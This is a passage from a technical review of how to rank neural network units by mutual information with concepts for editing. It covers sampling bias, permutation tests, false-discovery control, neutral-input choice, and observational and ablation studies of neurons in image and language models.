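The simplest remedy is to subtract $1/(2K)$ from every score. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) applies a correction of this kind, due to Panzeri and Treves, to MI measured in language models. It makes little difference there because the samples are very large. The subtraction leaves the ranking unchanged when all channels have the same $K$, but it brings the average score of unrelated channels close to zero, which helps if an editor uses scores as weights. About 68% of those channels then have a negative score, and an editor who sets negative scores to zero puts back almost half of the bias.

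Subtracting the average score expected by chance is also not enough when concepts have different numbers of inputs. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance*, repeatedly drew unrelated pairs of variables in samples of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and selected the sample with the highest squared correlation. The smallest sample was selected most often, and it kept an advantage after they subtracted the average expected by chance, because small samples also vary more. Likewise, an unrelated channel has a higher MI score for a concept with 20 inputs than for one with 200 about 80% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation under independence as well removed the bias for unrelated variables, but for related ones it favoured larger samples. Using the same number of inputs for every concept avoids both biases.

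Label permutation estimates the bias and the whole chance distribution from the data. The editor keeps the activations, shuffles the labels, recomputes the score and repeats this many times. Shuffling breaks any real association between activations and labels, so the average shuffled score estimates the bias. The share of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one is the p-value, the probability of scoring that high by chance. With more shuffles, it converges to the exact probability, which the table above gives for 20 inputs. For a channel that is on for eight targets and two neutrals, that probability is 0.023. If the editor searched for the best threshold, each shuffle has to repeat the search, or the p-value will not account for the error that searching adds.

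The number of shuffles needed depends on the purpose. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* uses 20 to estimate a bias, which is a mean and so needs relatively few. A significance test depends on the tail of the distribution, and 20 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/21. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* uses 100 for each cell, subtracting their mean as the bias and counting a cell as significant only if it exceeds their maximum. With a single score per channel, requiring the score to exceed the maximum of 100 shuffles would still pass about one unrelated channel in 101, or about ten in a layer of 1,000.

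Subtracting the shuffled average can overcorrect. Panzeri and Treves explain that shuffling fills cells of the table that are empty in reality, so the shuffled scores overestimate the bias. For example, a perfect on-off channel is never on for a neutral input until the labels are shuffled. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* likewise reports that the correction slightly underestimates MI when the true value is high and is more accurate when it is low. This is tolerable for locating channels because the overcorrection affects channels that stand out anyway.

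To correct for the error that comes from selection, the editor ranks channels on one set of inputs and scores the chosen ones again on a held-out set. An unrelated channel that reached 0.193 nats as the best of 50 would average about 0.027 on 20 fresh inputs. The second score still has a bias of $1/(2K)$, where $K$ counts only the fresh inputs, so dividing a small set in half doubles the bias in each half. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) shows the value of held-out data when a neural network is trained to estimate MI. As training went on, the estimate on the training data rose past the true value of 4 bits, while the estimate on held-out data peaked and then fell.

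Testing many channels against many concepts produces many false discoveries. A layer of 1,000 channels tested against 50 concepts gives 50,000 scores, of which about 2,500 would pass a 5% test even if no channel were related to any concept. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a score here needs a p-value below one in a million. With ten targets and ten neutrals, no channel could pass, because even perfect separation of the two groups, in either direction, happens by chance about once in 92,000 scores. Among 50,000 independent scores, the probability of at least one such separation is 42%. With 200 inputs per concept, the threshold is about 0.060 nats, which the 80/20 channel easily exceeds.

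The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected channels, instead of the probability of making any. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $i$ where the p-value is no larger than $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts everything up to that position. If 100 of the 50,000 scores pass, the limit is a p-value of 0.0001, or about 0.038 nats with 200 inputs. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence. An editor worried about shared neutrals can use a permutation test instead. This test pools all targets and neutrals, reassigns them to groups at random many times, and records the highest score over all channels and concepts in each shuffle. An observed score above 95% of these maxima is unlikely to be due to chance across the many scores searched, because each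 shuffle preserves the shared neutrals and the correlations between channels.

Using more inputs reduces all of these problems, and for key and value channels this takes little compute because scoring a prompt does not require an image. But the new inputs have to differ from the existing ones. Copying each of 20 prompts ten times leaves the MI unchanged and raises $K$ to 200, which makes a chance score of 0.193 nats appear highly significant. Prompts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a picture of a dog" may be little better than copies, so the effective number of inputs can be far below the nominal number.

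### Combining scores from several concepts

An editor who wants to remove several concepts at once needs one score per channel, and has to combine, or aggregate, the separate ones. Take ten target concepts and two channels. Channel A carries 0.30 bits about one concept and nothing about the other nine. Channel B carries 0.25 bits about each of the ten. These are true values, without sampling error. Four ways of combining them, one of them with two different cuts, give these results:

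| Rule | Channel A | Channel B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over concepts | 0.30 bits | 0.25 bits | A |
| Mean over concepts | 0.03 bits | 0.25 bits | B |
| One pooled label, "any target" | 0.004 bits | 0.25 bits | B |
| Number of concepts above 0.10 bits | 1 | 10 | B |
| Number of concepts above 0.28 bits | 1 | 0 | A |

The pooled figures assume equal numbers of targets and neutrals, with the targets divided equally among the concepts. Channel A is then on for 81% of the inputs with its own concept and 19% of all other inputs, so in the pooled set it is on for 25% of targets and 19% of neutrals, almost the same rate. Pooling can also hide a channel that responds to every concept. If a channel is on for 90% of inputs for five concepts, 10% for the other five and 50% of neutrals, it scores 0.147 bits for each concept but exactly zero for the pooled label.

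The maximum, which Deng and colleagues use, keeps a channel that matters for only one concept, which an editor needs in order to remove all ten concepts. The mean and the pooled label could leave such a concept untouched. The count treats a channel just above the cut the same as one far above it, and moving the cut can reverse the order, as the table shows.

The maximum is also the most exposed to sampling error, because it is the highest of several noisy scores. For an unrelated channel with $K = 20$, the median of the best score is 0.121 bits over ten independent concepts and 0.219 bits over 50, so results from lists of different lengths are not comparable. With 100 targets and 100 neutrals per concept, an editor using the maximum would tend to rank B above A, although A has the higher true value. Each of B's ten estimates has a standard error of about 0.05 bits, and the highest of the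 ten would average about 0.33 bits with separate neutrals for each concept and 0.31 with shared ones. A has only one informative score, so its maximum stays at about 0.30.

None of these rules determines what to do with channel B. It might respond to a feature that the ten concepts share and no other concept needs, such as being a breed of dog when all ten are breeds. Changing it could then help remove all ten. But it might respond to any prompt that names a physical object, and changing it would then damage thousands of concepts the editor meant to keep. The scores are the same in both cases. Some editing methods treat a response to most or all targets as a reason to leave a unit unchanged, whereas ranking by the mean would favor changing it.

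### Dividing by the largest score

To turn the combined scores into weights between 0 and 1, Deng and colleagues divide each by the largest among the channels:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\text{MI}_i}{\max_j \text{MI}_j}$$

Unless every score is zero, some channel gets a weight of exactly 1, even if no channel is related to the concept. For example, if a layer has 1,000 independent channels unrelated to a concept with 200 inputs, their average score is 0.0025 nats and the largest is typically about 0.029. The top channel then gets a weight of 1, and the average weight is about 0.09. If the layer also contained one 80/20 channel, with a score of 0.193 nats, the top unrelated channel's weight would be 0.15 instead. The weights can therefore be used to compare channels within a layer, but not to tell whether the layer contains the concept, and equal weights in two layers can correspond to very different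 amounts of information.

Romano and colleagues offer a scale that avoids this. They subtract the average expected by chance and divide by the highest value the measure could reach, less the same average. For a balanced on-off label that highest value is 0.693 nats:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\text{MI}_i - 1/(2K)}{0.693 - 1/(2K)}$$

The best of the 1,000 unrelated channels now gets a weight of about 0.04, and the 80/20 channel gets 0.28 regardless of the other channels in the layer. An editor could also set the weight to zero for every channel that fails a permutation test. If every channel fails, the score gives no reason to edit that layer.

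### The choice of neutral inputs

A score compares the concept with a particular set of neutral inputs, and a different set can change it completely. Suppose one channel responds to animals in general, being on for 90% of prompts that name an animal and 10% of other prompts. A second channel is on for 90% of prompts about dogs and 10% of all others. Both are scored for the concept "dog", with equal numbers of targets and neutrals:

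| Neutral inputs | "Animal" channel (bits) | "Dog" channel (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture and landscapes | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Half furniture, half other animals | 0.147 | 0.531 |
| Cats, horses and other animals | 0 | 0.531 |

With furniture and landscapes as neutrals, the two channels are indistinguishable, and an editor would change both. Changing the animal channel could also damage images of cats and horses. The difference shows only when the neutrals include other animals, so a neutral set should contain the concepts the edit is most likely to damage. But if the neutrals are all close relatives, as in the last row, the animal channel scores zero even though the model may still rely on it to draw a dog.

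The wording of the prompts also affects the scores. If every target prompt for the concept "dog" begins with "a photo of" and the neutral prompts do not, a channel that responds to the word "photo" will look like a dog detector. Writing both groups from the same templates removes that difference.

Selectivity measures also depend on which concepts are compared. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* derives the chance distributions of its scores and warns that its selectivity measure covers only the concepts in the chosen set and tends to be higher when the set is small. A neuron may look specialised for one concept because the researcher left out others it responds to.

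When there are several targets, an editor must also decide whether the other targets may serve as neutrals. Suppose the targets are ten dog breeds. If the neutrals contain no dogs, a channel that responds to dogs in general scores high for every breed, which is the same profile as channel B. If the neutrals for each breed are the other nine breeds, that channel scores close to zero for all ten, and an editor would overlook a channel that may be common to all the targets. Scoring channel B again with cats and horses as neutrals would show whether it responds only to dogs or to animals in general.

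## Observational studies: what high-scoring neurons look like

Several research groups have scored the units of trained networks against labels without changing the networks. Their results indicate how common high-scoring neurons are and how exclusively each responds to one concept.

### A search for "grandmother cells"

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical nerve cell that responds only to a single concept, such as one's grandmother. In *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (January 2026), Knauer and Rodner looked for artificial equivalents in TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions from tables of data. Their data came from emergency-department visits to a US hospital and had 64 features, such as heart rate and earlier admissions. They used TabPFN to predict death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of these, or admission to hospital. The concepts were the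 diagnostic codes of the visits, from broad groups such as transport accidents down to single diagnoses such as cardiogenic shock. The training sets had between 512 and 10,000 visits.

The network has 12 layers of 192 neurons, or 2,304 in all. For each concept, Knauer and Rodner ranked the neurons by MI, computed from real-valued activations. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of neurons whose MI with concept $j$ is at least as high as that of neuron $i$. The measure of saliency is the surprisal of that share:

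$$\text{surprisal}_{ij} = -\ln p_{ij}$$

The top-ranked neuron for a concept gets ln 2,304 = 7.74, and the bottom one gets 0. Selectivity is the part of a neuron's total surprisal that comes from one concept:

$$\text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{\text{surprisal}_{ij}}{\sum_{c} \text{surprisal}_{ic}}$$

Using ranks makes the chance distributions easy to derive. If no neuron is specially associated with any concept, every rank is equally likely, so $p_{ij}$ is approximately uniform between 0 and 1, and its negative logarithm has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Dividing one of $C$ independent exponential variables by their sum gives a beta distribution, so the probability of a selectivity of at least $s$ is $(1-s)^{C-1}$. The study takes the smaller of the two p-values and multiplies it by $2NC$, the number of tests on $N$ neurons and $C$ concepts. With 20 concepts, the probability of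 a selectivity of at least 0.73 by chance is $0.27^{19}$, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. Multiplying this by 92,160 tests gives about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

For each task, Knauer and Rodner tested the neuron-concept pair with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity. The ranks below follow from the published surprisals.

| Task | Neuron | Concept | Rank among 2,304 | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
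| Intensive care | 113, layer 12 | Congenital malformations | 5 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission | 49, layer 8 | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death | 78, layer 9 | Transport accidents | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | 62, layer 1 | Transport accidents | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four pairs passed the 5% test. Most neurons were neither salient nor selective, and no selectivity exceeded 0.73, so the search found no true grandmother cell.

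The two significant results are also weaker than their p-values suggest. Every concept has a top-ranked neuron, even a concept unrelated to the network, so a high surprisal alone is little evidence. The lowest possible $p_{ij}$ is $1/N$, and multiplying it by $2NC$ gives $2C$. Because this is more than 1, surprisal cannot pass the corrected test, and significance depends on selectivity alone.

A neuron can be selective mainly because it is uninformative about everything else. Neuron 113 has a surprisal of 6.13 and a selectivity of 0.73, which imply that its surprisals for all other concepts add up to only about 2.3, whereas random ranks would average 1 per concept. If some neurons carry little information about any diagnosis, a single high score by chance will make one of them look selective. The derivation does not allow for this because it treats a neuron's ranks for different concepts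 as independent, an assumption that Knauer and Rodner list among their limitations.

The same group repeated the search in April 2026 with *ConceptTracer*, on a newer version of TabPFN with 24 layers. They measured saliency by normalised MI itself and replaced the derived distributions with permutation tests. Each shuffle reorders the visits for all concepts at once, which preserves the relations between the codes. They dropped codes with fewer than 100 cases. Fewer than 1% of the neurons (at most 46 of 4,608) were significantly salient and selective. The concepts in the best pairs included obesity, depressive episodes and heart failure, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents. Because the model version, sample, score and test all changed, it is unclear why the earlier pairs disappeared.

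*ConceptTracer* also compared its search with classifiers that choose neurons for how well they predict a concept. The classifiers missed the most selective neuron-concept pairs, which is unsurprising because they ignore what else a neuron responds to. Ranking channels for editing by their MI with one concept has the same limitation.

### Neurons that track position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied the on-off score to OPT, a family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They studied neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. A ReLU follows these neurons, so the threshold is zero. In place of a concept, the label was the token's position in the text, from 1 to $T$ = 2,048. If $f_t$ is the share of texts in which a neuron is on at position $t$, and $f$ is its share over all positions,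 then

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[f_t \log\frac{f_t}{f} + (1-f_t)\log\frac{1-f_t}{1-f}\right]$$

Voita and colleagues computed the mutual information between token position and whether a neuron was active, using full-length passages of Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. They called a neuron positional if the result exceeded 0.05. Sampling bias is unlikely to explain such scores. With two states, 2,048 positions and a sample of $K$ tokens, the bias is about 2,047/(2$K$) nats, which reaches 0.05 only if the sample is as small as about 20,500 tokens, or ten full-length texts. Most of their analyses used more than 5 million tokens.

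The cut-off admits some neurons that are fairly weakly related to position. With natural logarithms, a neuron that is on for 66% of tokens in the first half of each text and 34% in the second scores 0.052, although position leaves most of its behaviour unexplained. A neuron that is always on in the first half and never in the second scores 0.693. The cut-off also excludes some neurons whose state is fully determined by position. For example, a neuron that is on for exactly the first 17 tokens of every text scores only 0.048, because MI cannot exceed the entropy of the neuron's state.

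They therefore also sorted the neurons by how activation varied with position. In models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, the most common type was oscillatory, switching on and off over alternating ranges of positions. The strongest of these were on if and only if the position fell within certain ranges, whatever the kind of text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons had staggered ranges that together covered every position, with none redundant. The larger models had no oscillatory neurons, and their positional neurons followed broader patterns, such as being on only before a certain point in the text.

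Positional neurons became more and then less prominent twice, once within roughly the first third of a model's layers and again in the rest, where the patterns were weaker. The researchers also trained new copies of the smallest model. A copy without positional encoding, the signal that normally gives each token's position, still developed positional neurons, but no oscillatory ones. With the encoding, oscillatory neurons appeared after 300,000 training batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. Since size and training both change which neurons are informative, someone editing a model cannot assume that a map made for another model applies to it.

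### How many neurons a grammatical label needs

Scores for single neurons miss information that several neurons carry jointly. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) estimated the MI between sets of neurons and grammatical labels such as tense or number in 36 languages. They compared fastText, which gives each word form a fixed vector, with the final layer of multilingual BERT, a language model whose 768-number vectors depend on the sentence.

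They built up each set one neuron at a time, always adding the one that most improved predictions on held-out words. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way would require training about 38,400 classifiers for one label if each candidate needed its own neural classifier. Instead, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the vectors for each label value, such as past or present tense. The distribution for any subset of neurons keeps only those neurons' means and covariances, so the model did not need to be refitted for each subset.

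Bayes' theorem converts these distributions into a predicted probability $q(v \mid h_S)$ of label value $v$, given the activations $h_S$ of the neurons in set $S$. The estimate of MI is then

$$\hat I(V;h_S) = H(V) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{q(v_n \mid h_{S,n})}$$

where the sum runs over $N$ test words. The better the predictions, the smaller the term subtracted. Apart from sampling error, the estimate cannot exceed the true MI, because a poor model of the activations only makes the predictions worse. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues divided it by $H(V)$, so that 1 would mean complete information about the label. They preferred this scale to accuracy, which could mislead. For Latin, the classifier was right slightly over 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well, and the normalised MI was about zero.

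With two neurons, fastText reached 0.306 on average, about twice BERT's figure. With 50, the gap had shrunk to 0.053. Adding neurons helped little beyond about 10 for fastText and 35 for BERT. These figures depend on a normal distribution fitting the data reasonably well. Past a certain number of neurons, the estimates fell, although true MI cannot fall when neurons are added to a set. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) attributes such declines to the normal model becoming less accurate as dimensions are added. In the 2020 study, the researchers reported the highest estimate for any subset, which is still a lower bound on the true MI.

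That 35 neurons suffice does not mean that the other 733 carry nothing, because this method passes over neurons that repeat what the chosen ones already provide. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, found signs of such repetition with a different ranking, based on the weights of a linear classifier. About 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons predicted parts of speech almost as well as all of them, with 95.9% accuracy against 96.0%. In another test they kept a fifth of the neurons in the trained classifier's input and set the others to zero:

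| Label | Top-ranked fifth | Random fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.2% | 28.5% |
| Syntactic categories | 75.1% | 71.1% |

For the syntactic categories, a random fifth of the neurons did almost as well as the best fifth. Editing only the top-ranked neurons would probably leave much of that information readable from the other neurons.

Weak associations can be even more widespread. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether each feed-forward neuron's average activation differed between inputs in different frequency bands. Between 62% and 68% of the neurons passed at the 1% level, when about 1% would pass by chance. With enough data, a significance test can therefore select most of a layer, so researchers have to use the size of the score to separate strongly informative neurons from the rest.

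### Ranking neurons for sparse probes

A sparse probe is a linear classifier restricted to a few neurons, and MI is one way to choose them. Gurnee and colleagues compared MI with other ways of ranking neurons on more than 100 properties of text, in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They estimated MI from real-valued activations with a nearest-neighbour method. They judged the probes on held-out text by F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The table gives averages over models and properties, using the best layer for each.

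| How the neurons were chosen | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference in means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a classifier on all neurons | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Search for the best subset | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

With one neuron, MI did as well as the difference in means but took about 110 times as long. The extra time comes from the nearest-neighbour estimate, and thresholding and counting would be much faster. With eight neurons, the two methods that evaluate neurons jointly did slightly better, as one would expect if ranking neurons individually selects some redundant ones.

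The comparison may make MI and the difference in means look more alike than they are, because the initial filter by difference in means left only 1,024 neurons per layer, or 50 for the subset search. This left little opportunity to observe MI's advantage on neurons that respond to a concept in two opposite directions.

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to distinguish compound words such as "social security" from phrases that shared only one of the words. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly, but over a much larger body of text, the same neurons were also active for a wide variety of unrelated phrases.

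Another neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score. Suppose, for example, that a neuron is on for 95% of title tokens and 0.1% of all others. Its MI score on a balanced set is 0.85 bits out of a possible 1. But if titles make up 0.1% of ordinary text, more than half of the neuron's activations come from other text. Editing the neuron would affect that text too, which the MI score doesn't show.

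### Scoring the features of sparse autoencoders

Many recent studies score the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Each number is called a feature or latent, and researchers hope it will correspond to one concept more cleanly than a neuron does.

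*MAxBench* (2026) selects features much as the channel procedure selects channels. It converts each feature to a yes-or-no variable at several quantile thresholds, computes the Matthews correlation coefficient with the concept label, and keeps the 16 best features. This coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, so it is closely related to MI.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses F1 to match on-off features to labelled image attributes. It also searches for small groups of features that match an attribute better than any single feature does, and notes that taking the highest-scoring features tends to produce redundant groups. To check a match, it tests whether the feature changes in the right direction between images that differ in exactly one attribute. This guards against features that respond to something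 that merely accompanies the attribute, but the test changes only the input, not the network.

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) still uses plain MI, computing it between class labels and the pulses of each neuron in a spiking network, an artificial network whose units communicate in pulses as nerve cells do. One cluster of neurons had both high MI and functional links to unusually many other neurons, and this relation was strongest between the last two layers. If other networks share this pattern, changing the most informative neurons could have wide side effects.

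The newer work agrees with two of the older findings, that single-unit rankings select redundant units and that few neurons are strongly specialised. The counts from 2020 and 2023, such as 35 neurons in BERT or ten in the smallest OPT model, apply only to those models.

### Why a high score does not establish use

These studies can all establish that a unit predicts a label on particular data, and some can estimate how few units are enough to predict it. None of the scores can show that the network uses the unit, because they depend only on activations and labels. Setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero would not change its MI score on the same inputs, although nothing later in the network could then depend on it.

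A neuron that detects a concept may make the model less likely to express it. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that detect small groups of tokens. Each was active for at least 95% of the occurrences of one to five tokens, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. When such a neuron is active, it adds a vector to the running representation from which the model predicts the next token. Comparing these vectors with the vocabulary showed which tokens each neuron makes more or less likely. Over 80% of the detectors suppressed the tokens that activated them. One detector for "weather" made "patterns" and "conditions" more likely as the next word and "weather" itself less likely. Silencing that neuron to stop the model from writing "weather" would, through this direct effect, make the word more likely.

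Gurnee and colleagues likewise caution that probing gives limited insight into causes. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, ranks the autoencoder features of an image model by how much larger their share of the total activation is where the concept appears. He treats classification accuracy only as a heuristic for finding features, and argues that the proper test is whether changing them removes the concept from an image or adds it to one.

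## Ablation studies: whether informative units are the ones the network uses

Ablation can directly test whether a network uses a unit. A researcher silences the unit, reruns the network on the same inputs, and measures how much the network's performance falls. To test a score such as MI, the researcher ranks the units by that score and silences them one after another, recording performance at each step. If the score identifies the units that matter, performance should fall faster than in a random order when the highest-ranked units are silenced first, and more slowly when the lowest-ranked are silenced first.

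In cumulative ablation, each silenced unit stays silent while further units are silenced. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, prefer this method because most networks have more neurons than their task requires, so removing a single one often has a negligible effect. For example, a neuron with a duplicate looks unimportant until its duplicate is also removed.

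### What to put in place of an activation

Silencing a unit means replacing its activation with something else. The usual choices are zero, the unit's average over many inputs, and its activation on another randomly drawn input (resampling). The choice can change the result. Suppose 10% of inputs are targets. One channel has an activation of 10 for targets and 0 for neutrals, and another has 6 for targets and 5 for neutrals. Both separate the classes perfectly, so they have the same MI with the label. The table shows how much each method changes the activation.

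| Channel and input | Zeroing | Mean replacement | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 channel, target | −10 | −9 | −10 in 90% of draws |
| 10/0 channel, neutral | 0 | +1 | +10 in 10% of draws |
| 6/5 channel, target | −6 | −0.9 | −1 in 90% of draws |
| 6/5 channel, neutral | −5 | +0.1 | +1 in 10% of draws |

Zeroing works well for the first channel because it removes the response to the concept and leaves activations on neutral inputs unchanged. Zeroing the second channel changes its activation by at least 5 on every input, although only a difference of 1 depends on the concept. If later layers rely on that constant 5, the network may fail on every input, and the channel will look important for reasons unrelated to the concept. Mean replacement largely avoids this problem, but it gives the first channel an activation of 1, which no real input produces. Resampling inserts only values that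 occur naturally, but it sometimes adds the concept's signal to a neutral input.

Experiments have not settled whether setting a unit's activation to zero or to its mean does less damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that zeroing did significantly less damage in convolutional image networks. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general. Zeroing did less damage in networks trained with dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, but mean replacement sometimes did less with other training methods.

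In a cross-attention layer, the choice between these constants matters for a value channel, where the constant passes into the layer's output, but not for a key channel, where a shift common to all tokens cancels out.

### The dispute over class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three image classifiers: a fully connected network for handwritten digits (the MNIST data), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a 50-layer one for the larger ImageNet collection. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a whole feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

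$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average for every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

Selectivity was a poor guide to importance. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had a rank correlation of 0.095 with the damage from silencing it. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so silencing more selective units tended to do less damage. This correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. On ImageNet, selective feature maps mattered no more than unselective ones.

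One reason may be that the index does not depend on how strongly a unit responds. A unit that averages 0 for all classes but one has a selectivity of 1, whether its average for that class is 0.01 or 10. An on-off MI score with a threshold of zero also does not distinguish weak responses from strong ones.

Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments using MI between a unit's activation and the class, and reported qualitatively similar results. This was a separate test because MI and selectivity can move in opposite directions. In the CIFAR-10 networks, for example, batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, lowered the feature maps' selectivity but raised their MI.

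These results all concern performance over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also looked at classes separately. They confirmed that removing one unit does little damage to a network's overall accuracy, but found that it significantly reduces accuracy on some classes. Amjad and colleagues cite a result from this work for AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Ablating the ten units in its fifth convolutional layer that were most informative about a class reduced detection of that class by more than 40% on average.

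The two findings are compatible. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes, a drop of 40 percentage points in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.04 points. Someone removing a concept wants a large drop on that concept and almost none elsewhere, so judging units by overall accuracy would make the most useful ones for that purpose look unimportant.

Not all units are so specific. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for particular classes, and some not at all. According to Amjad and colleagues, both this group and Zhou's found that silencing a class-specific unit sometimes improved recognition of an unrelated class. Checking an edit only for losses on other concepts would therefore miss some of its side effects.

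### Silencing neurons in order of information

The most direct test of MI comes from Amjad and colleagues. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10, with 35 or 50 copies for each combination of settings. They reduced each activation to on or off, with a threshold of 0 after a ReLU and 0.5 after a sigmoid, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Using more than two levels gave similar ablation results. The MNIST scores came from 12,000 images in ten classes, so sampling bias was negligible, at about 0.0004 nats for a neuron unrelated to the class.

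They ranked neurons by the entropy of the on-off state, by its MI with the ten-valued class label, and by what they call Kullback–Leibler (KL) selectivity:

$$\max_y \sum_{z\in\{0,1\}} p(z \mid y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(z \mid y)}{p(z)}$$

For each class $y$, the sum measures how much the neuron's behaviour on that class differs from its behaviour overall. MI is the average of this sum over the classes, weighted by how common they are, whereas KL selectivity takes the highest value. In an appendix, Amjad and colleagues also define a "labeled" MI, which computes the MI with a yes-or-no label for each class separately and takes the maximum. That is the rule Deng and colleagues use for combining concepts. The measures can rank neurons very differently, as two neurons in a network with ten equally common classes show:

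| The neuron is on for | MI with the class (bits) | KL selectivity (bits) | Labeled MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one class | 0.469 | 3.322 | 0.469 |
| Exactly five classes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.108 |

Someone editing the network to remove one class would prefer the first neuron, but MI with the ten-valued label ranks the second higher. The main ablation experiments tested this ten-valued MI, not the labeled version.

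Amjad and colleagues first ranked all the neurons in a digit-recognition network by MI in a single list. Silencing those with the lowest MI did more damage than silencing neurons at random. The extra damage was mild in networks trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and severe in networks trained with dropout. Taken alone, this result would suggest that MI is a useless or even misleading measure of importance.

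They attribute this to MI being much lower in the first hidden layer than in the second. First-layer neurons respond to general features that individually carry little information about the class, but the second layer builds its class-specific responses from them. Ablating neurons across the whole network from lowest MI to highest therefore silences almost all of the first layer before reaching the second, which leaves the second layer with almost no input.

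Within a single layer, the result was reversed. Silencing neurons with high MI generally did more damage than silencing neurons in a random order, and silencing those with low MI did less. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In a made-up example, two neurons in the first layer have MI scores of 0.1 and 0.2 bits, and silencing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points respectively. Two neurons in the second layer have scores of 0.5 and 0.6 bits, and silencing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. In each layer, silencing the neuron with the higher score does more damage, but over all four neurons the correlation between score and damage is −0.79.

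Ranking neurons within a layer worked better in some layers of the CIFAR-10 network than in others. In the third hidden layer, which has 250 neurons, about 70 were active. Silencing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while silencing all the others had a negligible effect. In the fourth layer, which has 500 neurons, 100 of the most informative were enough for full performance, but about 250 had to be silenced before the network lost its ability to classify. An edit that silenced only the top 100 in that layer could leave the network still able to classify, because the next 150 also carried the information.

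In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the MI ranking did little better than a random order. Amjad and colleagues suggest that neurons there carry class information jointly, since their states varied a lot but individually had little MI with the class. In sigmoid networks, MI was only very weakly related to importance. Results were inconclusive for networks trained with batch normalisation. These had more neurons with high MI, but silencing them selectively had little effect, possibly because they duplicated one another's information.

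Amjad and colleagues attribute their conflict with Morcos and colleagues to Simpson's paradox, but this explains only part of it. Morcos and colleagues also calculated correlations for each layer and still found no positive relation in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Those networks were convolutional and normally used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relation in networks with batch normalisation either. Their positive result comes from fully connected ReLU networks trained without it.

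### Encoded information and used information

Language models raise a further problem, because many studies judge a ranking of neurons by how well a classifier performs when it sees only the top ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov point out that the result depends on the classifier as well as on the ranking. They tested two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, on grammatical attributes such as gender and tense, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They compared three rankings:

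- Linear ranks neurons by the size of their weights in a linear classifier.
- Gaussian is the method of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, which adds one neuron at a time to build an informative set. Of the three, it is the closest to a ranking by MI.
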